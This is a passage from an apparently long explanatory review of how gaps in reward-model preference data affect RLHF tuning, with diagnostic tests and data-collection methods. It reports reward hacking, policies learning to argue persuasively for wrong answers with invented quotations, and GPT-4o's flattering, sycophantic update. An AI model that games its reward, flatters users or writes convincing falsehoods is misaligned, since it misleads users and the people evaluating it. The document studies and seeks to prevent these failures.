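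Wang and colleagues kept training with the small reward model stable for longer by adding safeguards. A KL penalty and a different way of averaging the loss allowed 550 steps, and also limiting extreme rewards allowed 950. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult chat prompts, rose from 48.7 in the first run to 50.8 in the second. But with a statistical correction for style it fell from 46.6 to 45.8, and the AIME 2025 score fell from 53.2% to 51.2%. The differences are small and the two runs used different settings, but the results suggest that preventing a collapse doesn't make the reward more accurate.

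Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Rufus-Air* with a much larger policy, an Amazon model that has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. In the last of eight training stages, they used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters and tried prompts from several preference datasets. Tuning on all the prompts in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably weakened the policy's programming and instruction following.

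The damage may have come from defective data rather than from tasks the reward model did not know. As a remedy, Chang and colleagues removed about a third of the examples because their recorded answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken. They did not select prompts by how well the reward model could judge them. Without figures for the loss, we can't tell how serious it was.

Their trial with HelpSteer3 is better evidence of a coverage gap. The reward model scored the collection's preferred answers, which other models had written, 6.65 points above the rejected ones on average, the widest gap among the three collections they considered. Yet when the policy wrote its own answers to the same prompts, the reward rose only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not score answers to these varied and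 complex prompts consistently.

Wang and colleagues' reward model was trained on HelpSteer3, and they tuned on HelpSteer3 prompts without the same loss of scientific reasoning. But their reward model was also nine times as large and their policy much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

For the final version, Chang and colleagues used the cleaned HH-RLHF prompts, a penalty on overlong answers and only 29 training iterations. Scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts and creative writing, rose by 6.0 and 14.4 points, while scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. A short run on simple chat prompts can therefore improve how answers read without much effect on mathematics or instruction following. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how many false claims tuning adds to ordinary answers.

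### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether tuning makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They tuned it with either a general reward model, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, or one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. In a programming task, they rewarded a policy when its code passed the two easiest of a problem's tests.

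Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge the answers. Evaluators of the reading task had the story and three minutes per answer, and the computer science and engineering students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people accepted answers as correct, whether or not they were, and how often they accepted wrong answers before and after tuning.

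| Task and reward | Change in acceptance | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Tuning made the models' answers more convincing but hardly more correct. In the reading task, the answers used invented or selective quotations more persuasively and contradicted themselves less often. The models' programs became harder to read but passed evaluators' tests more often. Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of standard training.

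Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute that description in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the story. Each was given only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The policy was given the beginning of the story, but the code cut the text so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question.

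Under these conditions there was little reason for accuracy to change. A policy that can only guess between two answers is right about half the time, however persuasive its argument is. Rewarding persuasion therefore leaves accuracy near 50%, roughly where Wen and colleagues' policies began and ended. People still become easier to mislead, because wrong answers now come with better arguments.

To test their criticism, the three researchers reran the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy justify its choice before giving it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning. Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, so the starting point is uncertain, but tuning made the policy much more accurate by either set of figures.

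They then removed the full story again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, which shows how much the story had contributed. But it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen slightly when they repeated the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains why the policy could not improve, but does not by itself explain why it got a little worse. This undercuts their statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, since the hacking disappeared while that information was still missing.

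Wen and colleagues replied that these features were intentional, since a judge without the document imitates people who judge long texts under time pressure and often cannot check everything. They also said that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. The first author added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll answered that those judges had other help deciding which arguments were right, and that the original paper never mentions the missing text.

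The reply's argument that some developers will use reward models that lack the necessary documents is reasonable, but it does not support the broader claim about standard training. A careful developer would notice that neither model could answer without the story, and would supply it. The reading experiment is best understood as a case of missing evidence, like the tenant's question about a lease, and supplying the story apparently fixed the problem.

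The criticism is weaker for the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, but most policies' prompts were complete. The reward also resembled what people do, since evaluators wrote only a few simple tests. The fault here was that the reward's criterion was too narrow to distinguish correct programs from those that work only in easy cases. Nobody has rerun this experiment with the full texts or repeated any of the human evaluations, so the increase in the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is provisional.

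### When tuning makes answers more accurate

Results are better when the reward model's training covers the task's prompts, answers and criteria, and its input includes the relevant evidence. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) met these conditions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, where a small language model had to answer questions at length from supplied passages. The reward models received those passages as input. They learned from answers that the language model had written before it was tuned, and workers judged those answers on the same task it was then tuned for.

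Wu and colleagues collected two kinds of feedback from the same workers. For ordinary preference training, workers compared whole answers, taking into account every error they could find. For the finer method, they marked each false or unverifiable sentence, each irrelevant passage and any missing information, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The finer method could then lower the reward at each false sentence, instead of only lowering a single score for the whole answer.

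In human and automatic evaluations, the policy tuned with separate rewards did better on every type of error, including false statements, than one only fine-tuned on example answers. It also did better than the policy tuned on ordinary preferences. Workers took about six minutes per question to give either kind of feedback, and they agreed with one another more about individual errors than about which answer was better. When accuracy matters, marking errors therefore seems a better use of the same time than choosing between whole answers.

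Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, built a test of 8,770 questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge, and used it to study how each stage of training affects false claims. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced false claims, but the effect depended on the domain.

Uneven coverage in the preference data would produce such a pattern, but so would differences in the models' prior knowledge of each subject. GPT-4 checked the claims from its own knowledge and agreed with human labels 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, but Li and colleagues counted only the claims it marked false, not those it marked unknown. The count could therefore miss errors about obscure matters, where a policy is most likely to invent something. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning on human preferences generally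 makes models less truthful.

### What separates harm from benefit

The cases where researchers measured correctness differ in whether the training signal could recognise an accurate answer and whether the policy could produce one.

| Case | Could the signal recognise accuracy? | Could the policy answer accurately? | Accuracy after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, texts written with documents preferred | Mostly | Often not, without the documents | Fell sharply |
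| Lin and colleagues, self-graded helpfulness | Only from memory | On well-known subjects | Mixed |
| Wen and colleagues, reading task | No | Rarely | About the same |
| ICLR Blogposts, full story supplied | Apparently | Yes | Rose |
| Wu and colleagues, separate rewards | Yes | Yes, from the passages | Rose |

Accuracy clearly rose when the answer to both questions was yes. If the reward model can't recognise accuracy, the outcome depends on what it rewards instead. Rewarding brevity helped Wang and colleagues' reasoning models because their answers had been needlessly long. Rewarding detail made Lin and colleagues' biographies less accurate because the model didn't know enough facts to fill them, but it did less harm on questions the model knew more about. A gap in the preference data therefore doesn't by itself determine whether accuracy falls.

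Harm is easiest to predict on questions that the supplied documents cannot answer. The general reward models that Coman and colleagues tested usually scored an invented answer above a justified refusal, and every invented answer to such a question is unsupported. Suppose a policy correctly declines 60% of the time, and the reward model scores invented answers one point higher than refusals. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy implies that tuning multiplies the odds of inventing an answer by about 7.4, so the policy then declines only 17% of the time. This is a prediction, not a measured result.

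## How can developers tell a coverage gap from other faults?

When tuning makes a model's answers worse, developers can rarely tell why from the answers alone, because a coverage gap, careless labels, a missing document or too much tuning can all lead to the same fluent mistake. They can narrow down the cause by measuring tuning's effect on each task separately, then testing the reward model on answers that differ in one respect at a time.

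### Three measurements for each task

For each task, the developer collects the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts just before and just after reward tuning. They compare the average reward and factual precision of the two sets of answers, and ask people which answers they prefer. The fact check has to be independent of the reward model. It can rely on experts, source documents or known solutions, but a second reward model trained on the same pairs may have the same gap.

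The earlier answers must come from the model immediately before reward tuning, because earlier training can also reduce precision. Lin and colleagues' model lost precision on biographies mostly during fine-tuning on human-written answers, before reward tuning began.

Counting claims and refusals also helps, because a policy can increase the share of its claims that are correct by saying less. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tuned a summariser on a reward for consistency with the source text. Its summaries soon became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

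A coverage gap is suggested when reward rises and factual precision falls on one task while precision on familiar tasks holds steady. If precision falls on every task, a general fault such as overoptimisation is more likely. If people also prefer the less accurate answers, the reward model may have learned their preferences correctly, including their failure to notice errors. If people like the new answers less, the reward model's scores match neither their judgement nor the facts.

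### A review without the relevant measurement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard behaviour evaluations before release were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

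The company had therefore measured what users liked but not the quality that the update damaged. This gap in evaluation doesn't prove that the preference data had a gap too. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the primary signal already covered the problem, but the new mixture gave it too little weight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the withdrawal, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post includes tests of the reward models on controlled pairs, which could have shown whether this explanation is right.

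### Changing one thing at a time

The developer first tests style by rewriting answers to make them richer or plainer without changing any facts, and records how far the score moves. It is best to compare two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that traces of rewriting appear in both.

Next the developer changes one fact and keeps the style fixed. Planted errors may be unusually easy to spot, so it is better to use the tuned policy's own mistakes. An expert corrects only the false statement, and the developer checks whether the reward model scores the corrected version higher. Both tests should cover a familiar task as well as the suspect one, since a reward model that fails on both tasks has a wider problem than a coverage gap.

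For the other tests, the developer can add the relevant source document to the reward model's input, ask experts to relabel a sample of its training pairs, retrain it with a few hundred pairs from the task, or train a larger model on the original pairs.

| Fault | Expected result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Task missing from the preference data | Correcting a fact moves the score on familiar tasks but hardly at all on this one; a few task pairs help a lot | Collect more pairs from the task |
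| Criterion missing from the data | Corrected facts raise the score, but justified refusals still lose to invented answers | Add pairs that this criterion decides |
| Evidence missing from the input | Correcting a fact starts to raise the score once the document is there | Supply the document in training and scoring |
| Wrong labels | Experts reverse many labels, mostly in one direction | Relabel with experts or give labellers more time |
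| Reward model too weak | More task pairs help little; a larger model learns the distinction from the same pairs | Use a larger reward model |
| Polish outweighs accuracy | Correcting a fact raises the score, but richer style raises it more | Add pairs in which a plain, accurate answer beats a polished, false one |
| Too much tuning | The reward model ranks the starting policy's answers well and the tuned policy's badly | Stop earlier, or label the tuned policy's answers |
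| Fault outside the reward | The reward model ranks accurate answers higher, or precision fell before reward tuning | Change the earlier training |

Several faults can occur together, and some results have more than one explanation. A reward model that never saw documents in training may ignore a document that contains the answer, so if giving it the document doesn't help, missing evidence could still be a fault. A larger model may succeed because it learned about the subject before preference training and used that knowledge to make up for a coverage gap.

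For example, Wang and colleagues got better results from their largest Nemotron-Cascade reward model than from their smallest, but this doesn't by itself show whether the smallest lacked capacity or suitable data. Retraining the smallest model on pairs from the task would help to separate the two explanations. Any extra training could improve the scores, so the developer would also need to retrain a copy on the same number of pairs from other tasks for comparison.

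Only parts of this procedure have been tested. Researchers have tested how many reward models respond to changes in style and facts, and the experiments with 4,000 grounded-answering pairs and the restored story show the effects of adding data and documents. The expected results of expert relabelling and the value of using all the tests in sequence are inferred from the mechanism.

### A worked case with invented numbers

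Suppose a developer tunes an assistant with a reward model trained on general chat, then compares its answers to 200 questions about recipes with its answers to 200 about income tax. All the numbers in this case are invented.

| Measurement | Recipes | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average reward | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| People prefer the tuned answer | 64% | 66% |
| Factual precision | 91% → 91% | 84% → 73% |

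On tax, the tuned model earns a higher reward and the human judges prefer it. Only the fact check reveals a problem, so the developer tests the reward model on 200 altered pairs from each subject.

| Test | Recipes | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Richer style, same facts | +1.1 points | +1.2 points |
| One fact corrected, same style | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |
| Corrected answer scores higher | 90% of pairs | 54% of pairs |

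A result of 54% on 200 pairs has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the reward model may do no better than chance on tax. With β at 0.5, the formula for the best policy implies that correcting a tax fact multiplies an answer's odds by only 1.2, while richer style multiplies them by 11.

To find the reason, the developer adds the tax office's guidance to the reward model's input. The figure rises from 54% to 57%, which is within the margin of error. The model already uses documents well when comparing answers about product pages, which is a task in its training data, so missing evidence is probably not the main fault. The training data contain no tax questions but include 60 pairs about household finance. Tax advisers relabel these pairs and reverse five of the labels, in no consistent direction.

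Retraining with 300 tax pairs raises the figure to 81%, while 300 extra recipe pairs leave it at 55%. A reward model ten times as large, trained on the original data, reaches 61%. The missing tax pairs are therefore the best explanation, though model size may contribute a little. If the guidance alone had raised the figure to 85%, the developer could have fixed the input instead of collecting tax pairs.

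The developer still has to tune the original policy again with the repaired reward model. If precision on tax stays near 84%, the diagnosis was probably right. If it falls to 73% again, something else in the tuning is causing the drop. The 300 tax pairs also need to be separate from the test pairs, and even a good result on a fixed test set doesn't prove that the bias towards polish is gone.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

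It takes much less work to hold back some preference pairs from training and check how often the reward model ranks them correctly. But these pairs come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they usually leave out the same tasks. Even a test that covers the right tasks can be a poor guide to what tuning will do.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's test results depend heavily on whose answers the test contains. They trained reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using pairs of the policy's own answers for some training prompts and answers from UltraFeedback for the rest. They used another reward model to supply all the labels and serve as the ground truth.

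| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback answers would choose the model in the first row, which was the worst of the three at ranking the answers it would score during tuning. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns more reward without getting better.

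The last column measures how widely the scores of the policy's answers are spread. For a prompt x, the reward variance is

Var = E[(r(x, y) − average reward for x)²],

with y drawn from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing every gap between them would leave accuracy at 100% and make the variance tiny. The policy then gets almost no signal about which answers to favour. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises this minimum tenfold. In their experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

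The proposed remedy is to consider variance together with accuracy, since a wide spread of scores doesn't help if the scores are wrong. One public reward model gave every policy the widest spread and the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but real quality did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. On a task missing from the training data, differences in polish may spread the scores widely and quickly push the policy in the wrong direction. If the scores hardly vary, tuning may barely change the answers, and the gap will do little harm unless someone expects tuning to improve them.

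In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used Wu and colleagues' question-answering data to tune small T5 language models for factuality, relevance and completeness, with reward models taken from different points in training. The accuracy of the factuality reward models ranged from 64% to 77%. For all three qualities, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best tuned language models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the most accurate reward models.

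The result is weaker than the title suggests, because other reward models scored the policies. The model that scored factuality was 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best reward model being tested, and the models that scored relevance and completeness were only about 70% accurate. Chen and colleagues also picked the best policies from many combinations of reward model and training time, so chance may have influenced which did best. The study gives developers a reason to test the tuned policy directly, but it does little to justify choosing a less accurate reward model on purpose.

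Reward models can also reach the right verdict for a reason that won't stay reliable during tuning. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language-model judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to tune the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

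Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasons the judges wrote before their verdicts. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound reason, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In one illustration, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the judge prefers a comforting reply because it has bullet points. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the exact rates depend on one model's ratings. The written reason also may not be what produced the verdict. But the different outcomes of tuning don't depend on those ratings, and the benchmarks didn't predict them.

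Some ranking errors are more serious than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows for a simplified policy that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never gives that answer, or if the score is below the policy's average. An undeserved high score for a common answer matters much more. Accuracy measures that took this into account usually predicted the results of tuning better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. It therefore makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to label the policy's own frequent answers first.

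### What a reward model's internal representations can reveal

A reward model may fail to score accuracy because it holds no information about accuracy internally, or because it doesn't use that information when computing its score. Probing can help distinguish these cases. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models hold information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict people's ratings of an answer from the hidden representation, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score.

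The classifiers had trouble judging correctness. For GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model with the highest average in the results table, the classifier chose among three levels and was right 87.3% of the time about harmlessness but only 51.5% about correctness. In an easier version with two levels, no listed model scored above 74.5% on correctness. Two reward models scored exactly 74.5%, and they also had identical scores for complexity. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers always gave the most common label. If so, no listed model did better on correctness in the two-level version than a classifier that ignored the answer.

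Wang, Huo and colleagues also tuned the same policy with each of ten reward models, which were trained on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. The reward models' results on each quality correlated above 0.8 with the tuned policy's win rate. But more data may have improved results on all the qualities together, so these correlations don't show that a correctness probe can find a particular gap.

A developer could train a similar probe on labelled answers about tax. If the probe separates true answers from false ones but the reward model's score does not, h already contains the necessary information, and the reward model may learn to use it from a modest number of tax pairs. If the probe also fails, the reward model may need the source document, more varied data or a stronger underlying language model.

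The same representations can give a rough measure of confidence. Wang, Huo and colleagues grouped the representations of known answers into clusters for each of the six qualities. During tuning, they ignored the reward for any answer too far from every cluster. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% for ordinary tuning and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. These win rates come from one training run.

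An answer's distance from familiar answers can flag an unusual format or language. But a false tax answer written as ordinary, helpful prose may be close to familiar helpful answers. The distance comes from the reward model's own representation, so it won't reveal the error if that representation doesn't distinguish a correct tax allowance from an incorrect one.

### Why several reward models can agree on the wrong answer

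Developers can also look for gaps by training several reward models and seeing where their scores diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 for each task and model size, using five versions of a T5 language model that differed only in their pretraining random seed. Within each set of 25, accuracy on held-out pairs varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models built on different versions scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. This disagreement grew as tuning moved the policy away from its starting point, which revealed uncertainty that didn't show up in the accuracy figures.

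Averaging the scores of five reward models also gave better results than using one. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time with five models each built on a different underlying version, 87.3% with five built on the same version, and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, which may have inflated all three figures.

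Averaging did not remove faults that every member of the ensemble shared. After tuning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in that data, so labellers had shown no preference for them. In summarisation, the average length doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble captures uncertainty well when it is unclear which answer is better, but that its members can all extrapolate in the same way once answers move far from the training data.

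The toy model of recipes and tax shows how a shared gap produces this agreement. Suppose a developer trains five such models on the same recipe pairs. All five learn a large weight on polish, while their weights on tax accuracy stay near their random starting values. Accuracy will then have small, slightly different effects on how the models score tax answers, but all five will score the more polished answer much higher.

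Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the argument general. Write the score from model j as q + c + u_j, where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_j is model j's own error. If these errors are independent and average zero, then for J models

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

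The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line. With five models, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25, the disagreement is 0.20 and the variance of the average score's error is 1.05. If the models share no error and have an individual variance of 1, the disagreement rises to 0.80 and the error variance falls to 0.20. The second panel is therefore much more reliable, even though its disagreement is four times as high.

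Developers cannot recover the shared error, c, from the scores alone. If true quality were higher by some amount and c lower by the same amount, every model's scores would be unchanged. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as a fact check, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

Afrin and Shihab then tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the reward models chose among 32 solutions written by a very weak model with 360 million parameters. On 120 test problems, choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct solution 10% of the time, though about 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. Averaging did 2.8 percentage points better than using the models one at a time.

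Disagreement between reward models is most useful for deciding which tasks to check first. It is more informative when the models are built on different language models and trained on different preference collections, since a task missing from one collection may be present in another. Strong disagreement about tax answers would then justify sending some of them to an expert, though tasks on which the models agree should still go through the fact check.

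## How can failures decide which preference data to collect next?

Once a fact check has shown that tuning makes answers about income tax less accurate, the developer has to decide which preference pairs to collect next. More pairs from ordinary chat would contain little about tax, and pairs about tax might not help if the accurate answer is always the better-written one. The policy's failures can guide the choice of both tasks and answers, because they show on which tasks the reward is misleading and which kinds of wrong answer it favours.

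### The collection loop

The procedure has eight steps, which a developer can repeat for as long as the fact check keeps finding new failures.

1. Sample the tuned policy's answers to a wide range of prompts, check their facts, and set aside those that earned a high reward despite a false or unsupported claim.
2. Group these failures by task and by the criterion that the reward model missed, such as "income tax, wrong amount" or "product page, should have declined". Test for other causes first, since new pairs won't supply a missing document.
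3. Collect fresh prompts for each group, including some that differ from the original failures in wording and detail. Keep a share of them out of training for step 8.
4. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt, and choose pairs in which accuracy and polish vary separately.
5. Give labellers the tax guidance, product page or other evidence. Give the reward model the same document if it will need it for scoring.
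6. Retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs together, so that it keeps what it learned about other tasks.
7. Tune the original policy again with the new reward model.
8. Measure factual precision on the held-out prompts, on familiar tasks, and on tasks that played no part in the loop.

The last step needs fresh prompts because the developer chose the old ones after the policy failed on them, and some of those failures may have been due to chance. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 tax questions correctly. It will miss about 20 on the first attempt. If it tries those 20 again without any changes to the policy, it will get about 16 right, which could look like a successful repair.

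### Which pairs reveal the weight on accuracy?

An answer can be accurate or wrong, and plain or polished, which makes four kinds of answer and six comparisons between them. Let a reward model score each answer as

r = w_a · a + w_p · p,

where a is 1 for an accurate answer, p is 1 for a polished one, and both are otherwise 0. The table shows how far the first answer in each comparison leads the second.

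| Comparison | Lead |
|---|---|
| Accurate, polished against wrong, plain | w_a + w_p |
| Accurate, plain against wrong, polished | w_a − w_p |
| Accurate, polished against wrong, polished | w_a |
| Accurate, plain against wrong, plain | w_a |
| Accurate, polished against accurate, plain | w_p |
| Wrong, polished against wrong, plain | w_p |

Suppose the new tax data contain only pairs like those in the first row, because a strong model wrote the good answers and a weak one wrote the bad ones. If labellers choose the accurate, polished answer 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that w_a + w_p is about 3. Weights of 3 on accuracy and 0 on polish fit these labels perfectly, but so do weights of 0 and 3. An accurate, plain answer would beat a wrong, polished one by three points under the first set of weights and lose by three under the second. Collecting more pairs of the same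 kind would not show which set is right.

The developer then adds pairs in which the accurate answer is plainly written and the wrong one is polished. Labellers who have the tax guidance choose the accurate answer 88% of the time, so w_a − w_p is about 2. Together the two equations have one solution, w_a = 2.5 and w_p = 0.5. The conflicting pairs alone would not have been enough, because weights of 1 and −1 also differ by 2, and a reward model with those weights would penalise polish.

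The mix of pairs can matter far more than their number. Suppose every pair differs in both accuracy and polish, a share s of the n pairs puts the two in conflict, and labels are about equally noisy in both kinds. The variance of the estimated accuracy weight is then proportional to

1 / [n · 4s(1 − s)].

A thousand pairs with half in conflict therefore measure w_a as precisely as about 5,300 pairs with 5% in conflict, or 25,000 with 1%.

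Pairs with matched style, like the corrected answers used to test the reward model, measure w_a directly and are often the easiest to make. They are also safer, because a real reward model may not just add accuracy and polish together as the formula does.

The same reasoning applies to any other feature that tends to accompany accuracy. If experts write all the accurate answers and the policy writes all the wrong ones, the reward model can learn to recognise the experts' style. If the preferred reply in every new pair about product pages declines to answer, the model can learn to prefer refusals everywhere. A better design uses each question twice, preferring an answer when the page contains the information and a refusal when it doesn't.

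### Which failures to repair first

A developer with many groups of failures and a limited budget needs a way to rank the groups. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *It Takes Two*, using policies built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to answer questions from the StackExchange websites. Their best reward model did well on its own test pairs, but when they compared answers from two policies on 1,000 prompts, its preferences differed from people's on 35% to 40% of the prompts (the paper contains both figures).

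They then estimated the risk that each prompt posed in tuning, with a measure called SEAM. In outline, it adds up the following product over a set of bad answers y to the prompt x:

P(policy writes y) · max(r(x, y) − r(x, good answer), 0).

A bad answer is useful only if the policy might produce it and the reward model scores it above a known good one. Lu, Shen and colleagues generated bad answers in three ways, and the most useful were those that GPT-4 wrote on request. The reward model reliably scored nonsensical text from automated attacks too highly, but this text was the least useful because the policy almost never produces anything like it.

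Removing the riskiest 20% of prompts from tuning improved the policy by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Keeping the riskiest prompts and adding five training examples for each worked better than adding examples for random prompts, and about as well as adding them for every prompt. The extra examples went to both the reward model and the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the better reward contributed. GPT-4 graded the answers for general quality, not factual accuracy.

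Multiplying probability by lead can also underrate rare mistakes, because the effect of tuning grows exponentially with the lead. The next table shows two prompts, each with one right and one wrong answer. The formula for the best policy gives the wrong answer's probability after tuning.

| Wrong answer | Starting probability | Undeserved lead | After tuning, β = 0.5 | After tuning, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
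| Common | 30% | 0.5 points | 54% | 76% |
| Rare | 1% | 2 points | 36% | 97% |

The product is 0.15 for the common mistake and 0.02 for the rare one. This ranking is right for gentle tuning, but with stronger tuning the rare mistake becomes the worse problem.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, develop this point into a general result. They describe the true quality of the starting model's answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally common, and assume that the reward model uses the same scale but may put the answers in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u, the average quality after ideal tuning is

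∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When β is 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards makes up 63% of what the tuned policy writes, and the half with the lowest rewards makes up less than 1%. The next table applies the formula to three reward models. Average quality before tuning is 0.50.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Average quality after tuning |
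|---|---|---|
| Correct order throughout | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worst 60% of answers in reverse order | 64% | 0.89 |
| Worst 10% of answers scored above all others | 82% | 0.37 |

The third reward model ranks more pairs correctly than the second, but tuning with it leaves the policy worse than before. To find the errors responsible, a developer can sample many answers to each tax prompt and send the few with the highest rewards to an expert. A random sample would mostly test parts of the ranking that hardly affect tuning.

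Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics instead of preference pairs. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a language model uses to grade answers to a particular prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the first rubrics, then revised them to distinguish between pairs of strong answers. In one medical case, two answers that diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one answer met.

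An 8-billion-parameter policy tuned with the initial rubrics on 5,000 medical prompts scored 0.300 on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts. Revising the rubrics with one pair of answers from a weaker model lowered the score to 0.291, while revising them with four varied pairs from stronger models raised it to 0.351. The better rubrics also delayed overoptimisation. Comparing very good answers can therefore reveal a missing criterion that comparing mediocre ones would not.

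### Searching for more of the same failure

A few failures are rarely enough to retrain a reward model, so developers need to find similar cases. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) searched a pool of preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. For each pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge the answers. People then checked a small part of the pool, using a search engine for factual claims and running code where necessary. These pairs formed the "gold" set, and pairs labelled by language models formed the "silver" set.

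In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. Let p be the probability that it gave to the correct choice in a gold pair. They retrieved k similar pairs from the pool, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up.

The number of similar pairs retrieved for each gold pair depended on how well the reward model judged it: eight if the model got it wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and one if it was right with 95% confidence. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. These rounds produced about 1 million pairs. A second stage, with no human involvement, used the best reward model and another trained only on human-checked data to filter tens of millions more. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

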